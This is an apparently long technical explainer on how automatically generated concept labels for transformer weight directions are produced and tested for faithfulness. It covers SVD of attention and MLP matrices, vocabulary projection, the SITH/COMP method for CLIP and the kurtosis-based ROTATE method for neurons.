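# Testing Automatically Generated Concept Labels for Directions in Transformer Weights

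## What a weight direction is and what it means to label one faithfully

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models and many image models. What it has learned is stored in its weights, large matrices of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers do. One line of work in this field splits a weight matrix into directions and uses software to label each one with words, such as "red" or "outdoor concert", without running the model on data. This produces thousands of labels, which need testing because some only look true of the model.

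### The parts that read and write

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an image transformer cuts a picture into patches. Each token or patch has a vector that runs through the whole network. At any point, this vector is the sum of its starting value and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it and "writes" by adding a vector back. Reading along a single direction means taking the dot product of the stream with that direction, which gives one number for how far the stream points that way.

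The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect the 17th coordinate, for example, to mean anything. If something in this space has a meaning, it is more likely a direction. A weight direction is a vector in this space that comes from the model's weights.

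Attention heads are the parts that move information between tokens. For a stack of stream vectors $X$, one row per token, a head adds

$$\text{head}(X) = A\,X\,W_{VO}$$

The attention pattern $A$ determines which tokens pass information to which, and the model computes it afresh for every input. The VO matrix $W_{VO}$, the product of the head's value and output matrices, determines what information they pass. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026), which introduces a labelling method called SITH, illustrates the difference with a picture of an apple. The attention pattern routes information from the apple patch to the token that summarises the image, and the VO matrix determines that this information is redness. Because only the attention pattern depends on the input, a researcher can study the VO matrix on its own.

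The other main parts are the neurons of the MLP layers, which work on one token at a time. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, the paper that introduces a method called ROTATE, describe the version found in many recent language models. Each neuron has two reading vectors, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$, and one writing vector, $w_{out}$. Given a stream vector $x$, it adds

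$$\sigma(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x)\;w_{out}$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. A neuron therefore comes with its directions ready made, though a single one often mixes several unrelated concepts. A VO matrix does not. In the CLIP image encoder that Gentile and colleagues study, it is a block of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, and someone has to choose how to take it apart.

### Splitting a matrix into directions

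The usual choice is singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of terms of the form strength × output direction × input direction:

$$M = \sigma_1 v_1 u_1^T + \sigma_2 v_2 u_2^T + \dots$$

The $u$ vectors all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the $v$ vectors. The strengths $\sigma_i$, known as singular values, are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. When the matrix acts on a vector $x$, each term adds $v_i$ to the output, scaled by $\sigma_i$ times the dot product of $x$ and $u_i$.

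A small case shows what this buys. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = 10\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} + 5\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand side fully describes what the matrix does, which is hard to see from the four entries on the left. The matrix takes the input's dot product with the first reading direction, (0.6, 0.8), and writes ten times the result along the first axis. It also takes the dot product with the second reading direction, (0.8, −0.6), and writes five times the result along the second axis. The input (3, 4) lies exactly along the first reading direction, so its dot products are 5 and 0, and the output is (50, 0). The input (4, −3) lies along the second, so its dot products are 0 and 5, and the output is (0, 25). Any other input is a weighted sum of these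 two, and its output is the same weighted sum of their outputs.

In this report, $u$ always reads and $v$ writes. Gentile and colleagues use the same letters but multiply in the opposite order, so in their paper the "left" singular vectors read and the "right" ones write. Each VO matrix in their CLIP model has 64 terms. Keeping only the strongest few gives the best possible approximation of the matrix with that many terms, so people tend to look at those first.

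A large singular value means that the head would strongly amplify any input along the matching reading direction, but such inputs may never occur. The directions may also be meaningless, since SVD returns perpendicular directions even for a matrix of random numbers. When two singular values are nearly equal, SVD barely determines the individual directions that correspond to them.

### Why a direction can be compared with words

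It may seem odd that a list of a thousand numbers could match a word at all. In a language model the link is the last step of the computation, where the model multiplies the residual stream by an output embedding matrix $U$ with one column per token in its vocabulary. That yields a score for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, adding a direction $w$ to it changes the scores by a predictable amount:

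$$(x + w)\,U = xU + wU$$

The vector $wU$ is the vocabulary projection of $w$. Its highest entries correspond to the tokens that the direction promotes and its lowest to those it suppresses, so the top tokens can serve as a label. The equation omits the model's rescaling of the residual stream before the last step and the effects of any later layers that might read $w$. The projection is therefore more reliable near the end of the network. With this in mind, Avrahamy and colleagues ran their main tests on middle-to-late layers in Llama-3.1. In Gemma-2, whose input and output embeddings are the same matrix, they also included an early layer.

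An image encoder has no vocabulary, but CLIP provides a substitute. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained together to place a picture and a matching caption close to each other in a shared space. A learned projection maps the image encoder's final stream vector into that space. Gentile and colleagues apply the same projection to a singular vector, then look for words and phrases whose text embeddings point the same way. CLIP's image and text vectors form two separate clusters even when they mean the same thing, so the method aligns them by subtracting the average image vector from the image vectors and the average text vector from the text vectors.

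### What the weights leave out

The older and more common way to label a component is to observe its activity as the model runs. A researcher feeds the model a large body of text, collects the passages that most strongly activate a neuron, and asks a second language model what they have in common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey this work and give "legal clauses" as a typical label. The strength of such a label is that it is based on how the neuron responds to actual text, but this also makes it depend on the dataset. If the texts contain no legal documents, a neuron that responds to legal clauses won't be recognized as such, and it may be confidently labeled after whatever other text activated it.

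Labelling from weights avoids dataset bias and doesn't require running the model on thousands of inputs. However, weights show only what a component would do with any input, not which inputs occur. "Data-free" methods can also still use some data. Gentile and colleagues subtract an average image vector computed from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images. Avrahamy and colleagues find their directions from weights alone, but for their tests a language model describes each direction using its top tokens and text that activates it. Every method is also limited to the words it has, whether a token vocabulary or a fixed pool of concepts, so any bias in that list takes the place of dataset bias.

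### Four claims that a label can make

When a paper reports that its labels are good, it could mean any of these:

- The label is coherent: its words fit together and a reader can see the theme.
- The label rebuilds the vector: combining the embeddings of its words gives something close to the original direction.
- The label predicts behaviour: inputs that match it set the component off, or the component pushes the output towards what the label names.
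- The model relies on the direction: take it away and the model gets worse at something the label would lead one to expect.

None of these guarantees the others, and a direction from CLIP shows how much they can differ. SITH labels the strongest writing direction of head 8 in the image encoder's last layer with five weighted phrases: "pink red" (0.31), "red telephone" (0.16), "red and white factors" (0.15), "scarlet reds" (0.15) and "red background" (0.14).

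As a piece of reading matter it does well. "Red and white factors" is a strange phrase, but nobody would miss the theme.

The five weighted phrases rebuild the vector only in part. If the printed weights are the raw coefficients of the fit, the rebuilt vector can be at most 0.91 long, because the weights add up to 0.91 and each phrase's embedding has length one. In a least-squares fit to a target of length one, the rebuilt vector's length equals its cosine similarity to the target (1 would be a perfect match). That similarity would reach 0.91 only if all five phrases had identical embeddings. If the phrases' average similarity to each other were 0.5, the cosine similarity to the target would be about 0.71. The direction therefore contains something other than red, or some aspect of red that these five phrases don't capture.

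The label "red" may fairly describe what this part of the head writes, but it doesn't predict what activates it. The paired reading direction has its own label, which includes "yellow green color" and "bluish yellow", and which Gentile and colleagues summarize as "yellowish". Going by the method's own labels, then, a yellowish patch makes the head add red to the stream, and a patch that points the opposite way makes it subtract red. The other strong pairs in this head follow a similar pattern, with orange going to purple and yellow to blue.

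Whether CLIP relies on the direction is a separate question. The edits in the paper switch off whole groups of vectors, so they don't show what the model would lose without this one. It might lose little, since *Beyond Components* (2025), a study of singular directions in language models, found that only a small subset of them contributes meaningfully to performance on a given task. Components can also compensate for each other, so removing one may have no visible effect even if its label described its function correctly.

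### Faithful or merely plausible

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations predates weight labelling. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge will believe it.

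They conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's workings would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation prove faithful by helping people perform better. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when they see highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

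Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about explanations of single predictions. Their definition needs adapting for a label on a weight direction, which describes what one part of the model does across all inputs. Such a label is faithful if it correctly describes what the direction does in the model. Coherence is then an aspect of plausibility. Gentile and colleagues measure it by asking a language model to rate each set of concepts from 1 (say, "vintage toaster" with "hiking") to 5 ("cat" with "feline fur"). This is a reasonable test of whether a label is readable, but the rating depends only on the words, so a coherent label would score just as high if it were attached to the wrong vector.

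It is harder to say whether rebuilding the vector tests faithfulness. It compares the label with the model's weights, which a coherence rating never does, but it does not test the model's behaviour. The clearest tests of faithfulness are tests of prediction and reliance, though these two can disagree. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for the explanations that language models give of their own answers, measuring separately whether a concept can be detected inside the model and whether it influences the prediction. For weight labels, Avrahamy and colleagues also score completeness separately from faithfulness, since a label can be true of a neuron and still cover only a small part of what the neuron does.

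So faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for this on the grounds that any explanation simplifies, and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. Researchers still haven't settled what to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, calls faithfulness "an open validation problem", because different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

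Whether a label is faithful matters because people already use these labels to edit models. The last four layers of the CLIP encoder contain 4,096 singular vectors, too many to inspect by hand, so Gentile and colleagues have a language model read the labels and score each one for a link to image backgrounds, or to unsafe content such as violence and nudity. They then delete the vectors that score high enough by setting their singular values to zero. This decision uses only the labels, not the images or the vectors themselves, so a wrong label can lead them to delete a harmless vector or miss one they meant to delete.

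## How labels are derived from weights

The way software produces a label affects both the errors the label is likely to have and how it performs on tests. For example, a method that favours coherent labels will tend to do well on a test of coherence, regardless of what the model does.

### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

The oldest method is vocabulary projection, which labels a direction with the tokens it promotes most. Mor Geva and colleagues showed that this can work for the output weight vectors of MLP neurons, which often promote a small group of related tokens. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to all the weight matrices of a language model, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-2.

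For a writing vector the projection needs little defence, since whatever a component adds to the stream eventually meets the output embedding matrix $U$. A reading vector never enters the stream, so it needs a separate argument. Suppose a neuron reads along $k$, so that its response to a stream vector $x$ is the dot product $xk$. Let $U'$ be a matrix that undoes $U$, meaning that $UU'$ is the identity. Then

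$$xk = x\,UU'\,k = (xU)(U'k)$$

The first factor is the stream expressed as token scores. The second, $U'k$, has one number per token, which gives how much that token's score adds to the neuron's response, so it can serve as the projection of the reading vector. The same method turns a VO matrix into $U'W_{VO}U$, a table with one row and one column for every token. Each entry describes how strongly attending to one token pushes the output towards another. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the table has about 2.5 billion entries, and people look only at the largest.

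The equation holds when $U'$ is an exact inverse and the list of tokens is complete. Dar and colleagues found that when they kept only the largest entries, to make the list short enough to read, the exact inverse represented the vector poorly. The plain transpose of $U$ did better, at least in GPT-2 medium and similar models, so they used that. With the transpose, a token's score is the dot product of the reading vector with that token's embedding. In GPT-2, which uses the same embeddings for input and output, this is roughly how strongly the neuron would respond if the stream held only that token. Listing tokens by this score is sensible, but deep in the network the stream holds much more than a single token, so labels on reading directions are less well supported than labels on writing directions.

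There is some evidence that the projection captures part of what weights do. When Dar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge the sentiment of film reviews and projected the changes in its weights, they got words that express opinions about films. They also used the shared vocabulary to transfer the weights of a fine-tuned classifier to a second model, which had never trained on the task. In only 30% of cases, the result reached about 70% accuracy on a film-review benchmark where guessing gives 50%.

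The labels also depend on which vectors are projected. For attention heads, Dar and colleagues paired each column of the value matrix with the matching row of the output matrix. These pairs depend partly on how the model stores the head. Multiplying the value matrix by an invertible matrix and the output matrix by its inverse can change every pair without changing the product of the two matrices, the VO matrix. Singular value decomposition avoids this problem because it depends only on the product.

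In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable* (2022), Beren Millidge and Sid Black decomposed the VO and MLP matrices of GPT-2 models. They kept the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream, projected each one onto the vocabulary and listed its top tokens. In one late head of GPT-2 medium, they found separate directions for writing, recording, newspapers and social media. The direction with the largest singular value in a head often gave only very common words, so a large singular value does not guarantee a meaningful label. To label directions in bulk, they had GPT-3 name the token lists.

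A raw token list of this kind is data-free, but it scores each token separately, which can make it misleading. If a direction mixes two ideas, the tokens closest to the mixture may all come from one of them, which would make the direction look as if it represents only that idea.

### Preparing an attention head in CLIP

Gentile and colleagues built SITH to handle such mixtures in CLIP's image encoder. Before a head reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, rescales the result to a fixed variance, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. The value matrix therefore acts on a processed copy of the stream. Gentile and colleagues begin by folding as much of this processing as they can into the weights, to get a matrix that acts on the stream itself.

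To account for the normalisation's learned weights, the method multiplies each row of the value matrix by the weight of the matching coordinate. To account for the mean, it subtracts each column's mean from that column. For example, if a column's entries are 5, 1 and 3, the stream vector (1, 1, 1) would produce a 9, although normalisation would have reduced that vector to zeros before it reached the head. After the subtraction, the column is 2, −2 and 0, and the vector correctly produces 0. The method also centres the rows of the output matrix, because the next normalisation would erase anything the head wrote along the all-ones direction. It leaves out the rescaling, which changes a vector's length but not its direction, so a singular value gives the strength of a term only up to a factor that varies with the input.

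The folded value matrix has 1,024 rows and 64 columns, and the folded output matrix has 64 rows and 1,024 columns. Their product is the VO matrix. Everything the head passes on goes through the 64 dimensions the two matrices share, so SVD finds 64 terms rather than 1,024.

Flipping the signs of both a reading direction and its paired writing direction leaves the matrix unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The program's numerical routine determines which version SVD returns. Gentile and colleagues ignore the sign when they compare the singular vectors of two models. But SITH builds labels by adding concepts without subtracting any, so it gives $v$ and $-v$ different labels. With both signs flipped, the pair labeled "yellowish" to "red" might have been labeled something like "blue" to "green". Both labels would describe the same part of the same head, so the label on one singular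 vector is incomplete without the label on its partner.

To compare a singular vector with text, Gentile and colleagues pass it through CLIP's final layer normalisation (LN) and the projection $W_p$ that leads into the space shared by images and text. They then subtract the mean image embedding $\mu_{img}$:

$$\tilde v = \text{norm}(W_p^T\,\text{LN}(v)), \qquad \hat v = \text{norm}(\tilde v - \mu_{img})$$

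Here "norm" means rescaling to length one. Each phrase in the concept pool is processed similarly, but the vector subtracted is the mean embedding of all phrases in the pool.

Every label uses the mean $\mu_{img}$, which comes from CC12M and is the exception to the paper's description of SITH as "fully data-free". SITH still depends on data much less than a method that labels each head by its responses to images, since a collection with no red objects would shift the mean only a little. A different collection would change the labels slightly, as would a different concept pool, because the pool sets the mean on the text side.

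The correction also may not suit singular vectors. A singular vector is a change that a head can make to an image's representation, and it may not lie in CLIP's cluster of image embeddings. Subtracting $\mu_{img}$ still moves every singular vector by the same amount. Applying $W_p$ to vectors from earlier layers is a further approximation. CLIP normally applies $W_p$ only to the output of the last layer, so applying it to a vector from layer 20 ignores whatever the later layers would have done with that vector. Gentile and colleagues name this as a likely reason why their method works less well in earlier layers.

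### Choosing the concepts

SITH now has a unit-length target vector and a pool of phrases with unit-length embeddings. The simplest way to label the target is top-k selection, which takes the $k$ phrases with the highest cosine similarity to it. Gentile and colleagues object that this can miss one of the concepts in a mixture. If a direction stands for "a red apple" and the pool contains only "red" and "apple", a label based on the nearest match will include only one of them. With a large pool, top-k selection usually returns near-synonyms.

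Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, an established algorithm, gets around this by looking at what is still missing:

1. Find the concept whose embedding has the largest dot product with the residual, the part of the target that the label doesn't yet explain. At the start, the residual is the whole target.
2. Add that concept to the label.
3. Refit the weights of all the concepts chosen so far by least squares, with no negative weights allowed.
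4. Subtract the weighted sum from the target to get a new residual, and repeat until the label has the desired number of concepts.

Ruling out negative weights keeps the label readable as a list of ingredients. Few people could make sense of "red minus 0.2 telephones".

The trouble with matching pursuit is that the concept that best fits the residual may have nothing to do with the concepts already in the label. Gentile and colleagues therefore change the first step. Their algorithm, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit or COMP, gives each candidate $\gamma$ a bonus for resembling the set $S$ of concepts chosen so far:

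$$\text{score}(\gamma) = r\cdot\gamma + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\gamma\cdot s$$

Here $r$ is the residual and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. The formula in the paper's main text divides by the number of concepts already chosen, which is zero in the first round, so the version above follows the pseudocode in the supplement by Gentile and colleagues. The bonus is zero until the label contains a concept, and then it is the candidate's average similarity to the concepts in the label. The match with the residual has full weight in every round. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary matching pursuit.

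This example uses invented numbers to show how the three methods differ. Suppose the target is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the pool holds four concepts, with embeddings rounded to two decimals. "Red" is closest to the target, so all three methods choose it first, with a weight of 0.8, leaving a residual of (0, 0.6, 0). The table lists the candidates for the second concept, with $\lambda = 0.3$.

| Concept | Embedding | Similarity to target | Match with residual | Similarity to "red" | COMP score |
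|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | chosen | – | – |
| reddish | (0.95, 0, 0.31) | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| crimson | (0.70, 0.30, 0.65) | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| telephone | (0, 0.60, −0.80) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

Top-k adds "reddish", the next most similar to the target. Matching pursuit adds "telephone", which fits the residual best. COMP adds "crimson", because its score of 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.39 is slightly higher than the 0.36 for "telephone". With the best weights, the combination of "red" and "telephone" has a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the target, compared with 0.84 for "red" and "crimson" and 0.80 for "red" and "reddish", which is no better than "red" alone.

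The choice depends on $\lambda$. Below about 0.26, COMP would also choose "telephone", and above 0.72 it would choose "reddish". Gentile and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and used 0.3 with five concepts for the labels they print.

"Crimson" is an improvement if the direction stands for a shade of red. If the head instead writes a mixture of red and telephones, matching pursuit has found the mixture and COMP has left out half of it to make the label more coherent. The bonus is no help in distinguishing these cases, since it depends only on the concepts and not on the head. It also gives COMP an advantage when a language model rates its labels for coherence, because the selection rule has already filtered out many of the concepts that would have lowered the rating.

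The filter is not very strict, though. In the label for the "yellowish" reading direction, "ground zeroes" has the largest weight. That label also has four concepts instead of the requested five, probably because the refitting step can reduce a concept's weight to zero, which removes it from the label. One label for another CLIP model has only two concepts left.

### The concept pool

A label can contain only entries from the pool, so Gentile and colleagues compared four pools. The first came from TextSpan, an earlier method for labelling CLIP's heads, and held 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. The second came from SpLiCE, which describes CLIP's image embeddings, and held about 15,000 common words and word pairs from image captions. The others were WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English with 153,000 entries, and ConceptNet 5.5, a multilingual collection of 1.35 million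 words and phrases. They chose ConceptNet because it gave the closest reconstructions with every selection method and at every label length.

The concept pools in SpLiCE and TextSpan omit concepts needed to label some directions accurately. SpLiCE avoids repetition by dropping concepts whose similarity to another exceeds 0.9, so it can't distinguish "cherry red" from "scarlet red". Both pools also leave out unsafe content. That is reasonable in a tool that generates text, but CLIP has directions for nudity and violence, and all of them would get harmless-looking labels from these pools.

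ConceptNet's size makes it easier to find a few phrases that lie close to any vector, including a random one. A good fit from a pool of 1.35 million phrases therefore means less than the same fit from a pool of 3,000. The pool also contains many phrases that few readers would know. For example, "cyanodiethylgold" is the second-heaviest concept in a reading direction that Gentile and colleagues summarise as "orange".

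An even stranger head, in the last layer, seems to deal with letters. CLIP can read text in pictures, and many of the images that match this head's directions carry watermarks. The label for its strongest writing direction is "mcos", "msfc", "mvcs", "mcls" and "µcs". Gentile and colleagues summarise this as "the letter M", which is probably right, but the evidence is in the spelling of the phrases, not their meaning. A judge who looked up what the abbreviations stand for would find no theme. ConceptNet also has few words for simple visual features such as edges, which earlier layers tend to represent, so a poor label in those layers may reflect a gap in the vocabulary rather than a meaningless direction.

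### Taking an MLP apart

An MLP's reading and writing matrices have to be decomposed separately because there is a nonlinear function between them, whereas an attention head's value and output matrices can be multiplied into one. In each singular pair from an MLP matrix, one vector lies in the residual stream and can be projected onto the vocabulary. The other is a pattern across the layer's neurons, which can't be projected onto the vocabulary directly.

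*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, which Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds on such a decomposition. They split the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into what they call detector–effector units. In each unit, a singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls how strongly a paired vector acts on the output. A large singular value does not always mean a large effect, so they also use Subspace Contribution Analysis to estimate how much each unit contributes directly to the model's predictions. Because the process needs no training, it takes orders of magnitude less compute than sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that researchers train to re-express a model's activity as a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. SVD makes the units perpendicular to each other, so if a layer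 uses overlapping directions for related concepts, SVD will return blends of them.

ROTATE drops that constraint and works on a smaller object, the weight vector of a single neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues look for nearby vectors that each carry only one of the neuron's concepts, so they need a way to recognise a single concept without knowing in advance what it is.

Their signal is kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values lie close to the average and a few lie very far from it. They compute it over the token scores $z$ of a vector's vocabulary projection, where $\mu$ is the mean score and $\sigma_z$ the standard deviation:

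$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma_z}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution zero. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a vector that raises ten tokens by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged has a kurtosis of 95. The kurtosis would be 5.1 if the vector raised 100 tokens, and −2 if it raised half the vocabulary.

As evidence for this signal, Avrahamy and colleagues examined neurons that earlier research had identified as representing a single concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. They also tracked the kurtosis of neurons in another model, OLMo-2, as it trained. Kurtosis started near zero and rose sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model learns.

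This is decent evidence that neurons with one concept tend to have high kurtosis. ROTATE relies on the converse, that a vector with high kurtosis has one concept, which doesn't follow. Kurtosis measures how few tokens a vector acts on, so a vector that acts on ten unrelated tokens scores as high as one that acts on ten names of colours. "Glitch tokens" are tokens that appeared rarely in a model's training data and whose embeddings have extreme lengths. A vector pointing at one of them has very high kurtosis but little or no meaning. The search kept finding such vectors, and Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude known glitch tokens from the start.

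### How ROTATE searches

For a neuron with weight vector $w$, ROTATE looks for a vector $v$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\,\log(1+\text{Kurt}(vU)) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

The first term rewards kurtosis and the rest penalises $v$ for pointing away from $w$. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in COMP.) Without the penalty, $v$ could be any vector with a peaked projection and might not describe this neuron, so the penalty's strength matters. Avrahamy and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda$ at 0.3. At that setting, raising the kurtosis from 5.1 to 95 lowers the loss by about 0.83, while turning $v$ from the direction of $w$ to one perpendicular to it raises the loss by 1. The penalty therefore keeps the search near $w$, but a large enough gain in kurtosis can still move $v$ far from it.

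The search itself uses a Householder reflection, which mirrors a vector in the plane perpendicular to some vector $h$:

$$v = w - 2\,\frac{h\cdot w}{|h|^2}\,h$$

Gradient descent adjusts $h$ until the loss stops falling. Despite the method's name, the transformation is a reflection rather than a rotation, but one reflection can take $w$ to any vector $v$ of the same length if $h = w - v$. For example, $h$ = (−2, 4) sends $w$ = (3, 4) to (5, 0), because $h\cdot w$ is 10 and $|h|^2$ is 20, so the formula subtracts exactly one $h$ from $w$. This explains why Avrahamy and colleagues saw virtually no difference when they used two reflections, which together make a true rotation. It also means that only the penalty and the starting point, not the reflection, limit which directions ROTATE can find. The search starts from a random $h$, which in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to $w$,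 so it begins very close to the neuron's own vector.

One search yields one vector, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel. Running the search again from another random start mostly finds the same one. Across 20 runs per neuron, the top-20 token lists from two runs shared on average 60% of the tokens that appeared in either list. To find different channels, ROTATE masks the tokens that made the channel stand out after each round. It sets to zero every score more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean (four in the best configuration). The next round computes kurtosis from the remaining scores, so it has to find a peak elsewhere. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds for each weight vector.

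A more usual approach would be to subtract each channel from $w$ before looking for the next. Avrahamy and colleagues tried this, but the resulting channels accounted for less of the original vector. Masking leaves $w$ intact, so the channels can overlap. In the best configuration, pairs of channels from the same neuron had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.22. The channels therefore don't add up to the neuron the way the terms of an SVD add up to the matrix. They do seem to be stable across random starts. For 50 neurons in Gemma-2, channels matched across four runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

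Even stable channels could contain tokens far from those the neuron itself promotes. To check that the channels weren't just reordering the neuron's own top tokens, Avrahamy and colleagues looked up the rank of each channel's top 50 tokens in the projection of the original vector. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97.1% of these tokens fell outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. They take this as a sign that channels bring out tokens that ordinary vocabulary projection does not surface. That is true, but tokens drawn at random would have a median rank of 128,000. By this measure, the neuron's own vector neither promotes nor suppresses a typical channel token much. The median can't show whether the ranks are clustered at both ends of the list, with some tokens strongly promoted and others strongly suppressed, which would change this interpretation. Only tests on the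 running model can settle whether such a channel describes the neuron.

ROTATE's design also limits it to finding directions that act on a few tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that some neurons track a word's position or regulate the model's confidence, and that the vocabulary may be unable to express such functions.

### From tokens to a sentence

At this stage, a channel is a vector with a list of tokens, and it remains to determine whether the channel promotes or suppresses them. Kurtosis is equally high in both cases because it uses a fourth power. Avrahamy and colleagues tell the two apart by skewness, which uses a third power and is positive when the extreme scores are mostly high. The effect also depends on the sign of the neuron's activation. In the gated design described earlier, the activation can be negative, and the neuron then suppresses the tokens its writing vector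 normally promotes, and vice versa.

One neuron in Gemma-2 shows why it is useful to include signs in labels. Its activation is positive on text about signs and comparisons, such as "x − y produces the same result as x + (−y)", and negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". One of its writing channels has "negative" and "positive" as its top tokens and promotes them when the activation is positive. Another has "wasn't", "weren't" and "didn't" on its suppressed side, so the neuron promotes those words when its activation is negative. A label that listed all these tokens without signs would suggest a neuron about negation in general, and would not show that the neuron promotes different words in different contexts.

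To describe a channel in a sentence, Avrahamy and colleagues give a language model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, the channel's top 50 tokens and up to five passages on which the channel is most active. The passages come from a sample of two million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. To describe the whole neuron, the same model then condenses the descriptions of 25 channels from each of the two reading vectors into at most 50 words, once for positive activations and once for negative ones.

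The language model's input includes passages that activate the channel, so if a description later predicts well what activates the neuron, its accuracy may come partly from those passages rather than from the weights.

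## Whether the labelled direction is one the model uses

A label can be faithful only if the model uses the labelled direction in its computation. SVD returns a full set of directions whether or not the model uses them. Some of these directions are also arbitrary, because different sets of vectors can describe the same matrix equally well.

### A direction and its opposite

SVD does not determine the sign of each singular pair, so a label on $v$ describes only what the head adds when the residual stream points along $u$. When the stream points the opposite way, the head adds $-v$.

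In a late head of GPT-2 medium, Millidge and Black found a direction with words about fire at one end of its token list and words about ice at the other. The label "fire" would describe only half of what the direction does. Such opposites were a special case, and more often the two ends covered different aspects of one broad concept.

The weights can't show whether the model uses both ends. If every input to the head has a positive dot product with $u$, then "fire" is a complete label, and "ice" applies only to inputs that never occur. But a model can use both ends. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model into parts, each with one reading vector and one writing vector. Some parts seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input lay on the positive or the negative side. When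 they needed a single sign for a part, they ran the model, averaged the part's response over the tokens where the part mattered, and took the sign of the average. The same method would work for singular vectors, but the labels would no longer be data-free.

One can also label both ends of the direction. A token list already contains both, since the lowest entries for $v$ are the highest for $-v$. SITH would need a second run on $-v$. Reversing the first label wouldn't work, because SITH subtracts the same average image embedding from both vectors, so the results no longer point in exactly opposite directions.

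### Near-equal singular values

Suppose a matrix handles two concepts, one along each axis, with strengths of 10 and 9.9, and a little noise connects them:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 9.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without the noise, the singular vectors would be the two axes. For a symmetric matrix like this one, the noise turns them by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.1}{10 - 9.9} = 2$$

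so $\theta$ is about 32 degrees. The top singular vector is now (0.85, 0.53). If the axes stood for "fire" and "rain", both singular vectors would be mixtures of the two, although the singular values have hardly moved (they are now 10.06 and 9.84). With a second strength of 5 instead of 9.9, the same noise would turn the vectors by only about 1 degree.

Wedin's theorem, from 1972, gives a general limit. If noise $\Delta$ changes a matrix $M$ into $M + \Delta$, the angle between the old and new top singular vectors satisfies

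$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma_1(M) - \sigma_2(M+\Delta)}$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the largest singular value of the noise. In the example the limit is 38 degrees for the close pair and just over 1 degree for the other. When two singular values are exactly equal, any two perpendicular vectors in the plane they span will do. The plane itself is still well defined, so a label for the plane could be faithful where labels for the two vectors would not be.

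A trained model's weights are fixed, so "noise" here means any change to them that shouldn't matter, such as rounding or a few more training steps. If such a change would turn the direction labelled "fire" into a mixture of fire and rain, the original label was partly due to chance.

A reader raised this objection to Millidge and Black's results because their plot seemed to show that nearly all the singular values of a VO matrix were either about 10 or about 0. The reply was that the plot was misleading because it extended past the matrix's rank of 64, and the sudden drop there made the earlier values look flat. In a corrected plot, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none was very close to its neighbours.

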